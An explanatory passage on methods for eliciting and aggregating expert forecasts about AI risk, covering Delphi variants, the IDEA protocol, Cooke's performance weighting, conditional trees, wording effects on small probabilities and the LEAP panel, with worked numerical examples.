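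### Delphi variants that keep the disagreement

In 1970 the information scientist Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method that does not seek consensus. Hsu and Sandford, in *The Delphi Technique*, describe its aim as producing the strongest possible opposing views on an issue for policymakers to consider. The organisers first set out the issue and the options, and ask panellists where they stand. Later rounds explore why panellists disagree and what each position assumes. Panellists then reconsider the options, but the exercise can still succeed if outliers keep their positions to the end.

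*The art in policy Delphi practice* (Vicente Oliva, 2026) reviewed 164 policy Delphi studies and found that, in practice, unspoken ideas about what counts as "credible" often bias the results towards agreement. Researchers also disagree about how much support an argument needs before it represents the panel. Some set the threshold at 51% and others at 75% or 80%, and many find it convenient to choose it only after seeing the first-round answers. A view held by one or two experts in fifty would not meet any of these thresholds. A planner who wants such views should decide in advance how to handle arguments that few experts support.

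The disaggregative Delphi turns the disagreement into scenarios. Tapio (2003), in *Disaggregative policy Delphi*, developed it for Finnish transport policy out of concern that researchers tend to pick scenarios according to their own views. Respondents saw past trends in the economy, road traffic and carbon dioxide emissions from traffic. They then estimated the probable and the preferable course of each up to 2025, and explained how such a future would come about. Tapio grouped similar answers using cluster analysis, a statistical technique, and filled out each group's numbers with its members' arguments. Asking separately about probable and preferable futures also helps with sincerity, because respondents who can record what they hope for have less reason to slip it into their forecast.

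A common form of cluster analysis starts with each expert as a separate cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until the analyst stops it. Suppose the 47 central answers on the planner's panel are spread fairly evenly from 30% to 70%, and the distance between two clusters is the gap between their nearest members. The two 99% answers merge at once, and the central answers soon form a single cluster. Stopping there gives three scenarios, based on 1, 47 and 2 experts. The 3% expert is 27 points from the central cluster and the 99% pair is 29 points away, so one more merger would add the 3% expert to the central cluster and leave two scenarios. The result still depends on the analyst's judgment, but that judgment is now a stopping rule that others can inspect.

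A later study, *Lessons Learned from a Two-Round Delphi-based Scenario Study* (Schmalz, Spinler and Ringbeck, 2020), also used hierarchical clustering to develop scenarios. The Millennium Project, a futures research network, describes a method that treats the panel's outputs as a network and allows one item to belong to several clusters with different strengths. Overlapping clusters suit AI scenarios because the same development, such as automated research, could appear in both a hopeful scenario and a disastrous one.

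### IDEA and the 2025 AI risk models

The IDEA protocol takes its name from four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first study the question and answer it privately. They then see one another's anonymous answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who tries to bring out evidence and misunderstandings without pushing for agreement. Each expert then privately gives a second estimate, and the organisers combine these estimates. It is uncertain whether the discussion helps. Rowe and Wright found no compelling evidence that panels who talk between rounds are more accurate than standard Delphi panels, and they suspect that eloquent panellists may gain too much influence.

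For each quantity, the expert gives four answers in order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the first two. The extremes come before the best estimate, as in Morgan's airport interview. Experts choose their own level of confidence, so the organisers stretch or shrink the ranges to make them comparable. Suppose one of the planner's outliers gives a range of 80% to 99%, a best estimate of 95% and a confidence of 60%. To obtain a 90% range, the organisers multiply the distance on each side of the best estimate by 90/60. The lower end becomes 95 − 15 × 1.5, or 72.5%. The upper end becomes 101%, which is impossible, so they cap it at 100%. The adjustment is therefore crude near the top of the scale, where this expert's view lies.

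Two papers from December 2025 apply the protocol to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break a risk into a chain of events and estimate each part without AI. They then ask experts how each estimate would change if AI systems reached a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of capability. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use the method to model nine kinds of cyberattack. In each model,

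expected yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Because the factors multiply, moderate disagreements about each one can produce an extreme disagreement about the total. An expert who is three times as pessimistic as a colleague about each of the four factors gets a total 81 times as high. A planner who saw only the totals would think this expert was an outlier with one startling belief, rather than someone with four fairly ordinary ones.

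Nine cybersecurity specialists estimated the factors for one of the nine models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the panel gave the least guidance about the most capable AI systems, which matter most for a severe scenario.

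The researchers combine the answers by simulation. They fit a distribution to each expert's estimates, draw thousands of random values from it, and pool the values from all the experts. If eight experts expect damage of about $10 million and the ninth expects $10 billion, the ninth expert's distribution still gets a ninth of the total probability. The median stays at about $10 million, but the mean rises to $1.1 billion, almost entirely because of that one expert.

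The method's developers acknowledge that it does not capture extreme tail events well. One reason is that each expert gives only a best estimate and a range. Suppose an expert is 90% confident that an attack would cause between $1 million and $100 million of damage, with a 5% chance of less and a 5% chance of more. If the analyst fits a log-normal distribution, a common choice for losses, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the damage exceeds about $760 million. If losses above $100 million instead follow a power law in which doubling the damage halves the chance of exceeding it, that threshold rises to $5 billion. Both distributions fit the expert's answers equally well, so the estimate of extreme losses depends on which one the analyst chooses. A planner who cares about such losses should ask the expert about them directly. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers from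 their cyber models for decisions yet, and present them mainly so that other experts can find out where they disagree.

### Language models as simulated experts

Because qualified people are scarce, the researchers estimated the other eight risk models using large language models instructed to answer as particular kinds of expert. Where human estimates were available for comparison, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities but often much lower quantities. They also produced a lower total risk, and the gap widened as the benchmark tasks became harder. Their ranges were narrower than the human experts', especially for very capable AI systems.

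These differences all make the simulated panel less useful to a planner looking for tail views. Its estimates are least alarming and most confident where human experts are most divided. A human expert also reviewed the simulated estimates to catch implausible ones, which is sensible quality control but could remove the answers a stress test needs. Agreement within a simulated panel is also weak evidence if the personas run on the same language model, since they share its training data and its mistakes.

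It is also unclear what it would mean for a simulated expert to be sincere, because philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. A planner can still test for some of the behavior that normally comes with sincerity. One test is whether the model gives the same probability when the wording or the persona changes. If the probability jumps from 2% to 30% because the prompt describes a worried researcher, whoever wrote the prompt has in effect chosen the answer. Another is whether the model acts in line with its forecasts. If it puts the chance of a major attack at 30%, the planner could ask it to divide a security budget and check whether the allocation fits that forecast.

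When a language model is used to imitate a human expert, however, the relevant belief is the expert's. The planner should then compare the simulated answer with what that expert, or someone very like them, says. Outliers are the hardest experts to imitate, because there are few of them to check the answers against. A language model can quickly list ways AI might come to do 99% of a laboratory's research, and some may be worth putting into a scenario, but they are not evidence that any informed person expects this to happen.

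### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, set out his method for weighting experts by performance in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). The organisers mix the questions they care about with "seed" questions, whose answers they know or will soon know but the experts do not. For AI, a seed question might concern an unpublished benchmark result. The experts give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for every question, which divide the possible values into four bands.

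The calibration score measures how well an expert's bands match reality. With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true value below the 5th percentile, nine in each of the middle bands and one above the 95th. Let p_i be the expected share of true values in band i, s_i the observed share and N the number of questions. The organisers calculate

D = 2N Σ s_i ln(s_i / p_i)

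The calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. It is 1 for a perfect match and falls quickly towards zero as the match gets worse.

The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the organisers take an interval slightly wider than the range containing the experts' answers and the true value. The score is Σ p_i ln(p_i / r_i), averaged over the questions, where p_i is the probability assigned to the expert's band i and r_i is the fraction of the interval that band covers. An expert whose 90% range spreads evenly over the middle nine-tenths of the interval scores zero, and one whose 90% range covers only the middle fifth scores about 1.1. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, but drops to zero if calibration falls below a cut-off.

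Suppose three experts estimate the share of a laboratory's research that AI will do by 2030, and the planner wants the probability that this share passes 90%. Experts A and B hold conventional views, and C is the outlier. The calibration cut-off is 0.05.

| Expert | True values in each band | Calibration | Information | Weight | Chance of passing 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 7, 9, 2 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 42% | 2% |
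| B | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0% | 1% |
| C | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 58% | 40% |

With equal weights, the combined probability is about 14%. With performance weights, it is 0.42 × 2% + 0.58 × 40%, or 24%. Expert B, whose narrow ranges missed eight of the twenty true values, gets no weight. If B and C had swapped their results on the seed questions, C would get no weight and the combined probability would be 1.4%. The three opinions about AI are the same in both cases, so the seed questions alone change the estimate by a factor of 17.

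This gives the planner a reason other than popularity to listen to an outlier. But seed questions test how well experts judge their own uncertainty, and C could be excellent at that while holding a mistaken theory of AI progress. Twenty questions also reveal little about rare events, since a well-calibrated expert would expect only two of the true values to fall in the outer bands. Performance weights have usually done better than equal weights on seed questions held back for testing, but those questions are quite different from a forecast about 2030.

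Cooke designed the weights so that, over many seed questions, experts can expect to earn the most weight by stating their real percentiles. As with the scoring rules for short-range forecasts, this incentive applies only to questions that somebody can check. Expert C could answer all twenty seed questions honestly, earn 58% of the weight, and then exaggerate the answer to the one question of interest.

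### The ice-sheet elicitation

In one Cooke-style elicitation in climate science, the upper tail mattered more than the middle. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) asked 22 experts how much water the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to the oceans. The researchers could not simply take the tail from ice-sheet models, which poorly represented some of the processes that could cause rapid ice loss.

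For a world 5°C warmer by 2100, the weighted panel's median estimate of sea-level rise from the ice sheets was 51 centimetres, and its 95th percentile was 178 centimetres, more than three times the median. For 2°C of warming, the estimates were 26 and 81 centimetres. After adding melting glaciers and the expansion of warmer water, the researchers put the total rise in the hotter world at more than two metres at the 95th percentile. They concluded that coastal planners should consider scenarios of more than two metres this century.

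Bamber and colleagues compared their upper figure with the highest value in the IPCC's 2013 report, which was less than half as large. The comparison is slightly unfair because the IPCC's value was the top of a range with at least a 66% chance of containing the truth, whereas theirs was the top of a 90% range. The researchers also considered whether different processes might turn out badly at the same time. Allowing for such links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. A panel that estimated each ice sheet separately and assumed independence would have missed this increase.

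The two-metre scenario came from the tail probabilities of a whole panel, weighted by performance, rather than from one eccentric expert, so a planner could defend it without arguing that a minority was right. A panel on AI could produce a severe scenario in the same way if its organisers asked each expert for a 95th percentile as well as a best guess.

### Conditional trees

Percentiles show how likely an expert thinks an extreme outcome is, but not how it might happen. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find this out in *Conditional Trees* by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They first asked each person for the probability of AI-related extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the human population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. The interviewees then named earlier events that would substantially change that probability,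 and the researchers turned these into 75 forecasting questions with precise conditions.

Each event had to be at least 10% likely in the interviewee's opinion, but this probability could be conditional on an earlier event in the tree. Interviewees could therefore describe extreme outcomes without having to judge very small probabilities. Three 10% steps in a row, for example, form a path with a probability of one in a thousand.

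The researchers then asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was, and how their forecast of extinction would change if it did or did not happen. From the answers they calculated the question's "value of information", the size of the change that a forecaster should expect from learning the answer. One standard way to calculate such a value uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

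If p is the forecaster's current probability of catastrophe, c the probability of the early event, and p₁ and p₀ the probabilities of catastrophe with and without it, the question removes this fraction of the uncertainty:

[H(p) − c H(p₁) − (1 − c) H(p₀)] / H(p)

Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 2% chance. An early event with a 10% chance of happening would raise this forecast to 11%, and its absence would lower it to 1%. Learning whether the event happened would remove about 13% of the forecaster's uncertainty on average. A more dramatic event would raise the forecast to 50%, but it has only a one in 1,000 chance of happening, so learning whether it happened would remove just 1.3%. The dramatic event might make a better scenario, but the planner would learn much more from monitoring the more likely one.

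McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference. The most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and drawing an ineffectual response, scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. The popular questions were a weak comparison, however, because nobody had chosen them for how informative they were about extinction.

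Another highly rated question is whether, by 2030, AI systems will do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Scenario writers can use an event this specific as a concrete episode, and monitoring teams can watch for it. If an outlier says such an event would triple their estimate but doesn't change the estimate when it happens, the planner has reason to doubt the original figure.

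The experts mostly preferred questions about advanced capabilities and whether developers had managed to align AI with human intentions, while the superforecasters gave more weight to concrete harms. The experts were all very worried about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so it is impossible to tell whether the difference comes from their training or their opinions. This matters for the planner because the nine-times figure reflects only what the sceptical superforecasters found informative, and a worried expert's most valuable warning sign may look unimportant to them. The method also takes a lot of resources, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

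### The premortem

In a premortem, the leader of a team about to start a project asks everyone to assume that the project has failed badly and to spend a few minutes writing down why. Each person in turn then reads out one reason until the list is complete, and the leader uses it to strengthen the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the exercise in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). He drew on a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, who found that people explained an event at greater length when they took it as certain.

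The planner could tell all fifty experts that it is 2031, that AI has been doing 99% of the laboratory's research for a year, and that the department was unprepared. The 47 experts in the middle would then have to explain an outcome they consider unlikely, and might think of routes to it that the two outliers had missed. A reverse stress test similarly starts from the damage and looks for causes. The planner's exercise also lets sincere dissenters describe their worries without seeming disloyal, because the leader has asked everyone for bad news.

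The same protection makes the answers hard to interpret. A premortem elicits what people can imagine, so a respondent may vividly describe a disaster they think has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. The planner cannot tell this account from one whose author expects it to come true. A long list of causes also does not make failure more likely, although Morgan's warning about detailed storylines suggests it will seem so to the people who wrote it. The planner should therefore collect everyone's probabilities before the exercise, and afterwards ask each expert privately how likely they think each listed cause is.

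## Experiments on wording and small probabilities

The same person can give very different numbers in answer to two questions that mean the same thing. The problem is worst for tail probabilities, because nobody has the experience to tell whether 2% or 0.0002% is more reasonable for something that has never happened.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

In a public survey that accompanied the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and US according to Williams, about the same existential risks that the experts and superforecasters forecast. Answering in percentages, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

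The researchers then surveyed the same sample again with a different question. They first showed respondents ten events with known probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then estimated the probability of each catastrophe by filling in X in a "1-in-X" chance.

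| Respondents and format | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| XPT experts, percentages | 6% | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters, percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's median estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for extinction caused by AI. In a budget for a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, a drop of that size, from a 2% chance to 1 in 30 million, would cut the expected loss from $20 billion to about $33,000.

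In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a 2024 interview by 80,000 Hours, Karger suggests that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked her for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, she said she was optimistic. The journalist asked whether that meant zero, and she replied that it was more like 15%. Someone who thinks in whole percentages has few ways to say "possible, but extremely unlikely", and 1% or 2% may be the smallest number that comes to mind.

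The second survey replaced percentages with "1 in X" and also gave respondents a list of examples, some of them very rare, so it cannot show which change affected the answers. Respondents had already answered in percentages, so some may simply have changed their minds.

The examples clearly had some effect. When the researchers removed the rarest ones in a later version, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list. They seem to have meant that extinction was as unlikely as anything they had been shown, so their number depended on which examples the researchers had listed. The answer of 1 in 30 million may therefore be no closer than the 2% was to a belief that respondents would act on.

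The number format could also have contributed. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a risk as smaller when it is written as "5%" rather than "1 in 20 people". If so, a mildly worried person would choose a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format to express the same worry. That fits the direction of the change in the survey, but this effect is unlikely to account for a factor of 750,000.

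A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed an experiment to separate the two explanations. Before answering, one group would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Another would see "1 in X" chances of fairly common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). Tiny answers from the first group would suggest that the rare examples lower people's estimates, while tiny answers from the second would suggest that the "1 in X" format does.

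The answer format barely changed the size of the AI risk relative to the total in the survey. The median for AI-caused extinction was 40% of the median for extinction from any cause when respondents answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in the "1 in X" format. Respondents had a fairly stable idea of how AI compared with other dangers, but almost no fixed idea of how large any of the dangers was.

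### Whether experts would do the same

By September 2024 the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views on the risks, so the question would shape their answers less, and superforecasters are more fluent in probabilities than the public.

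Both reasons are sensible, but even a much smaller effect could be enormous. Another reader supposed that the change of format lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000. The superforecasters' estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction would then be about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' about 1 in 330,000. The experts' estimate, originally eight times the superforecasters', would become slightly lower than theirs.

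The experts' views were firm. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either side of the XPT. But a person can hold on to "3%" through months of argument because they have repeated it often, without ever asking themselves whether they mean 1 in 33 or 1 in 3,000.

In a post written with the institute about its research plans, Morris says that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but give an unlikely event too much weight when asked to think about it. A planner who interviews experts about a catastrophe may therefore raise their estimates just by bringing it up.

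Real events do little to show which small probability is right. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a one in a million chance. If none of them happens, that is only weak evidence against the first forecaster, whose estimates imply a 37% chance of that result. With 500 disasters, the chance that none happens falls below 1%, so a long enough series of questions could expose a forecaster who says 1% too freely. To test an estimate of 1 in 100,000 as severely, the organisers would need about 500,000 questions.

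The institute therefore planned to test forecasters in simulated worlds, where researchers know the true probabilities, and to check whether forecasters contradict themselves. It also planned to ask them for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning.

Some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters cannot tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the lower figure as if it were the higher one, without waiting for the results. One reader of Morris's post replied that people rarely think about one-in-a-hundred-million events, so they are probably much more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse. If that is right, rounding up would add to an exaggeration already in the data.

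### Fixed values or fixed probabilities

When the unknown is a quantity, such as the share of a laboratory's research that AI will do, the organisers can ask an expert about it in two ways. In the probability format, they divide the possible values into bins, and the expert gives each bin a probability. In the quantile format, which Cooke's method uses, they fix the probabilities, and the expert gives a value for each.

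In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues compared the two formats in a study of 1,147 people recruited online. Participants answered sets of six questions about quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate. In the quantile format, they gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles.

The quantile format did much better at identifying good forecasters. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first survey and in the last was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for probabilities. Accuracy in the three middle surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and last surveys for quantiles, compared with 17% for probabilities. The researchers used a different accuracy score for each format, which may explain part of the gap.

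In their simulations, when a quantity turned out far from what anyone would have expected, only poor forecasters who had put extreme probabilities on the outer bins could get a perfect score in the probability format. So if AI does 99% of the laboratory's research by 2030, the planner should not conclude from that result alone that the two experts who said so are good forecasters.

The bins can also hide an extreme view. If the highest bin is "90% or more", an expert who expects 91% and one who expects 99% give the same answer. For a quantity with no upper limit, such as damage from cyberattacks, experts can also infer from the top bin what the organisers consider extreme. Quantiles avoid both problems, but some people find them confusing. For instance, a few participants in the study gave a 75th percentile lower than their median, or values that rose and then fell. The study's outermost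 quantiles were 5% and 95%, so the results do not cover one-in-a-million events.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. *Eliciting Expectations* (2024), a paper on financial surveys, tested accuracy by giving participants a known distribution of percentage changes and comparing their reported beliefs with it. Participants who stated an average directly put it much too high, and confidence intervals gave unreliable measures of volatility. Participants who built up a whole distribution reported both more accurately. In every format, people accurately reported *differences* in average and volatility between distributions. This matches the public survey, where changing the format changed the reported levels of risk but not how the risks compared with each other.

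### Two dates for the same machine

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports similar effects among people who know the subject. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. It asked one group when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked another group about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation.

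The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every occupation until 2116, even though occupations seem to consist of tasks and the two dates should therefore be close. The dates for a 10% chance were 2027 and 2037. These forecasts are now out of date, and they were changing quickly even then, with the 2047 estimate 13 years earlier than the one from the previous year's survey. But a gap of more than 60 years between the 50% dates appeared in all three surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

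Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have thought of occupations as involving more physical work than tasks do, or have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question asked only about feasibility.

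The survey also varied the format. Half of the respondents used the probability format, giving the probability that a milestone would be reached by certain years. The other half used the quantile format, giving the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. For machines that can do every task, the first group's 50% date was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. Grace and colleagues did not know which was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. Zhu and colleagues found greater consistency for quantiles, but this does not show that quantiles are more accurate, because forecasters can be consistently too early.

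These effects can both create and hide outliers. In 2023, an expert who expected full automation by 2050 would have looked radical compared with the combined date for occupations but ordinary compared with the date for tasks. The planner should compare an expert's answer only with answers to the same question in the same format.

### When a share of votes became a probability

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) described slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops cures for cancer. The survey then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 as best matching what had happened.

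In the first version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) presented the average expert's answers, 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, as the chance of each scenario. A critic pointed out that the experts had forecast how many people would choose each scenario, which is different from how likely it is. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may well give that candidate an 80% chance of winning.

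In a slightly simplified version of the critic's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, the expert still expects 20% to choose "rapid". The expected share is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

LEAP scored the answers by squared error, so 36% is this expert's best answer. If LEAP had used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, because that is the share the expert considers most likely. An expert with the same belief who misread the question as asking for a probability would write 23%.

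The reverse calculation is more troubling for a planner. An expert who shares these assumptions about the panel and answers 23% must give rapid progress only about a 4% chance, since 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% is about 23%. The share an expert predicts equals their own probability of rapid progress if they expect the whole panel to agree and be right, but few people would expect that of any panel.

It is also unclear which question people answered. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question. Other respondents probably misread it too, since even the researchers mixed up the versions in their own report.

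The researchers gave two main reasons for their wording. The first was that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the organisers can still count the panel's votes and reward accurate forecasts. This is the usual reason for asking for a meta-prediction. The second was that the researchers trusted the panel more than any single member. Karger imagined a stubborn panellist who will say "rapid" whatever happens. This panellist's forecast of what the other experts will say could still be useful, even though the panellist's own verdict would be worthless.

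That is a good argument for someone who wants a reliable central estimate, but a planner looking for tail views needs to know what Bob thinks. The LEAP question is better for dissenters than reciprocal scoring in one respect, because the panel votes in 2030, after the events, and a sincere outlier can expect colleagues to have changed their minds by then. Under the same assumptions about the panel, an expert who gives rapid progress a 95% chance should forecast a share of about 87%.

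The researchers corrected the report, which now describes the 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". They also corrected *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post announcing the project. Karger added that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, because each rested on several pieces of evidence. That seems fair, since most of the other questions were about measurable things such as electricity use. But people are likely to quote a figure for the chance of rapid AI progress without the report's other findings.

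The critic suggested asking each expert for three estimates instead: the probability of each scenario, the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress had been rapid. The first would show what the expert believes. Organisers could score the second, and also the third if rapid progress occurred.

### How slow is "slow"?

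Another critic objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. The critic gave this combination less than a 1 in 1,000 chance by the end of 2030, and noted that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Respondents had no way to say that progress would be slower than this. Calling such a future "slow" might also have led them to regard it as the least progress possible.

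One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so an expert who expected almost no progress could choose "slow", and one who expected far more than the rapid scenario could choose "rapid". Other people had complained that the slow scenario had already come true. The author also said that the question was never meant to capture extreme possibilities, that more scenarios would lengthen an already long survey, and that other LEAP questions covered a wider range.

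The reply is a reasonable defence of the survey, but it also means a planner can't use this question to find tail views. An expert who thinks AI progress has stalled gets the same label as one who expects kitchen robots. Adding the options "slower than any of these" and "faster than any of these" would lengthen the survey by two lines and identify the people the planner most wants to interview.

### What a question writer can do

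The simplest precaution is to ask for each important tail probability both as a percentage and as "1 in N". With only fifty experts, the planner should ask everyone both ways, with other questions in between, and have half the panel start with each format. If an expert says 2% and later 1 in 5,000, the interviewer can point out that 2% is 1 in 50, which is a hundred times as high. The interviewer can then ask which figure the expert would rather defend, so that the expert at least chooses knowing that the two differ.

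The "1 in X" format is awkward for large probabilities, since an expert who gives catastrophe a 60% chance would have to write "1 in 1.67". *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* also advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, as respondents to the public survey had to do. A common denominator solves both problems. If every chance is given out of ten million, a coin landing tails is 5 million, being killed by lightning is about 33 and a newborn becoming president is 1. The 60% expert would say 6 million, and an expert who gives catastrophe a 2% chance would say 200,000, about 6,000 times the risk from lightning.

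The planner should also ask for comparisons, which seem to change less with the question's format than absolute numbers do. An expert can first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. Respondents may pick the lowest figure on a list, so the planner should include both common and rare events as examples and vary them between experts. It also helps to tell experts what their answers imply. If someone gives all biological catastrophes a 1% chance and natural pandemics 0.8%, the interviewer can ask whether they really think natural pandemics account for most of the risk.

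Finally, the planner should report the results of both formats side by side. Averaging 2% and 1 in 5,000 gives about 1%, which hides the disagreement and nearly ignores the lower answer. Karger recommends checking whether a decision changes when one group's forecasts replace another's, and the same check works for formats. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and would remove the entire risk of a $1 trillion disaster. It is worth buying at 2%, and also at 1 in 5,000, where the expected loss is $200 million. It is not worth buying at 1 in 30 million, so the planner would have to find out which number the experts believe before spending the money.

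## Surveys and panels: how wide the spread is and who is in the tail

A planner who consults fifty experts can interview every outlier but cannot tell how common their views are in the field. Surveys of hundreds or thousands of people can help if the planner looks beyond the median.

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 AI researchers gave the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the range was 0% to 100%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed these answers and found a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so about 66 researchers, perhaps more, gave 70% or higher, and at least as many gave zero or very close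 to it. The mean is about three times the median because an answer can lie 95 points above 5% but only 5 points below it.

Between 38% and 51% of the survey's respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. An expert who says 10% is therefore hardly an outlier, even though that is twice the median estimate.

Kauk also asked 241 large language models the question. Their mean answer was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of the models' explanations, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. A planner who used the models in place of the researchers would miss most of the tail.

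### Two kinds of spread in LEAP

LEAP's organisers deliberately chose experts whom policymakers were likely to consult. The 339 experts on the original panel included highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists from non-governmental organisations. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the first three surveys, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes per survey and wrote explanations averaging 92 words. An explanation of that length is often enough to reveal a misreading, but too short to set out a scenario.

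The experts disagreed widely. When asked what share of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, a quarter of them said more than half and another quarter said less than 10%. But the differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small, so a planner could not have used profession to predict who would be in the tail.

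For quantities like this, LEAP asks each expert for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, which lets the researchers separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose half of a panel expects AI to do 40% of a laboratory's research, the other half expects 60%, and every expert's forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. Each central estimate is 10 points from the panel's average of 50%, so the variance between experts is also 100. Disagreement and individual uncertainty therefore each account for half of the total variance of 200.

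The real panel's results were close to this example. Across LEAP's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation to disagreement among experts, which produces tail views, and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty, which produces tail probabilities. A planner who collected only best guesses would miss the second part, about half of the variation.

### Social impact and AGI in the spring 2026 wave

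In LEAP's eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists forecast how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. They used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Credit cards are at Level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts, on average, gave a 35% chance to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

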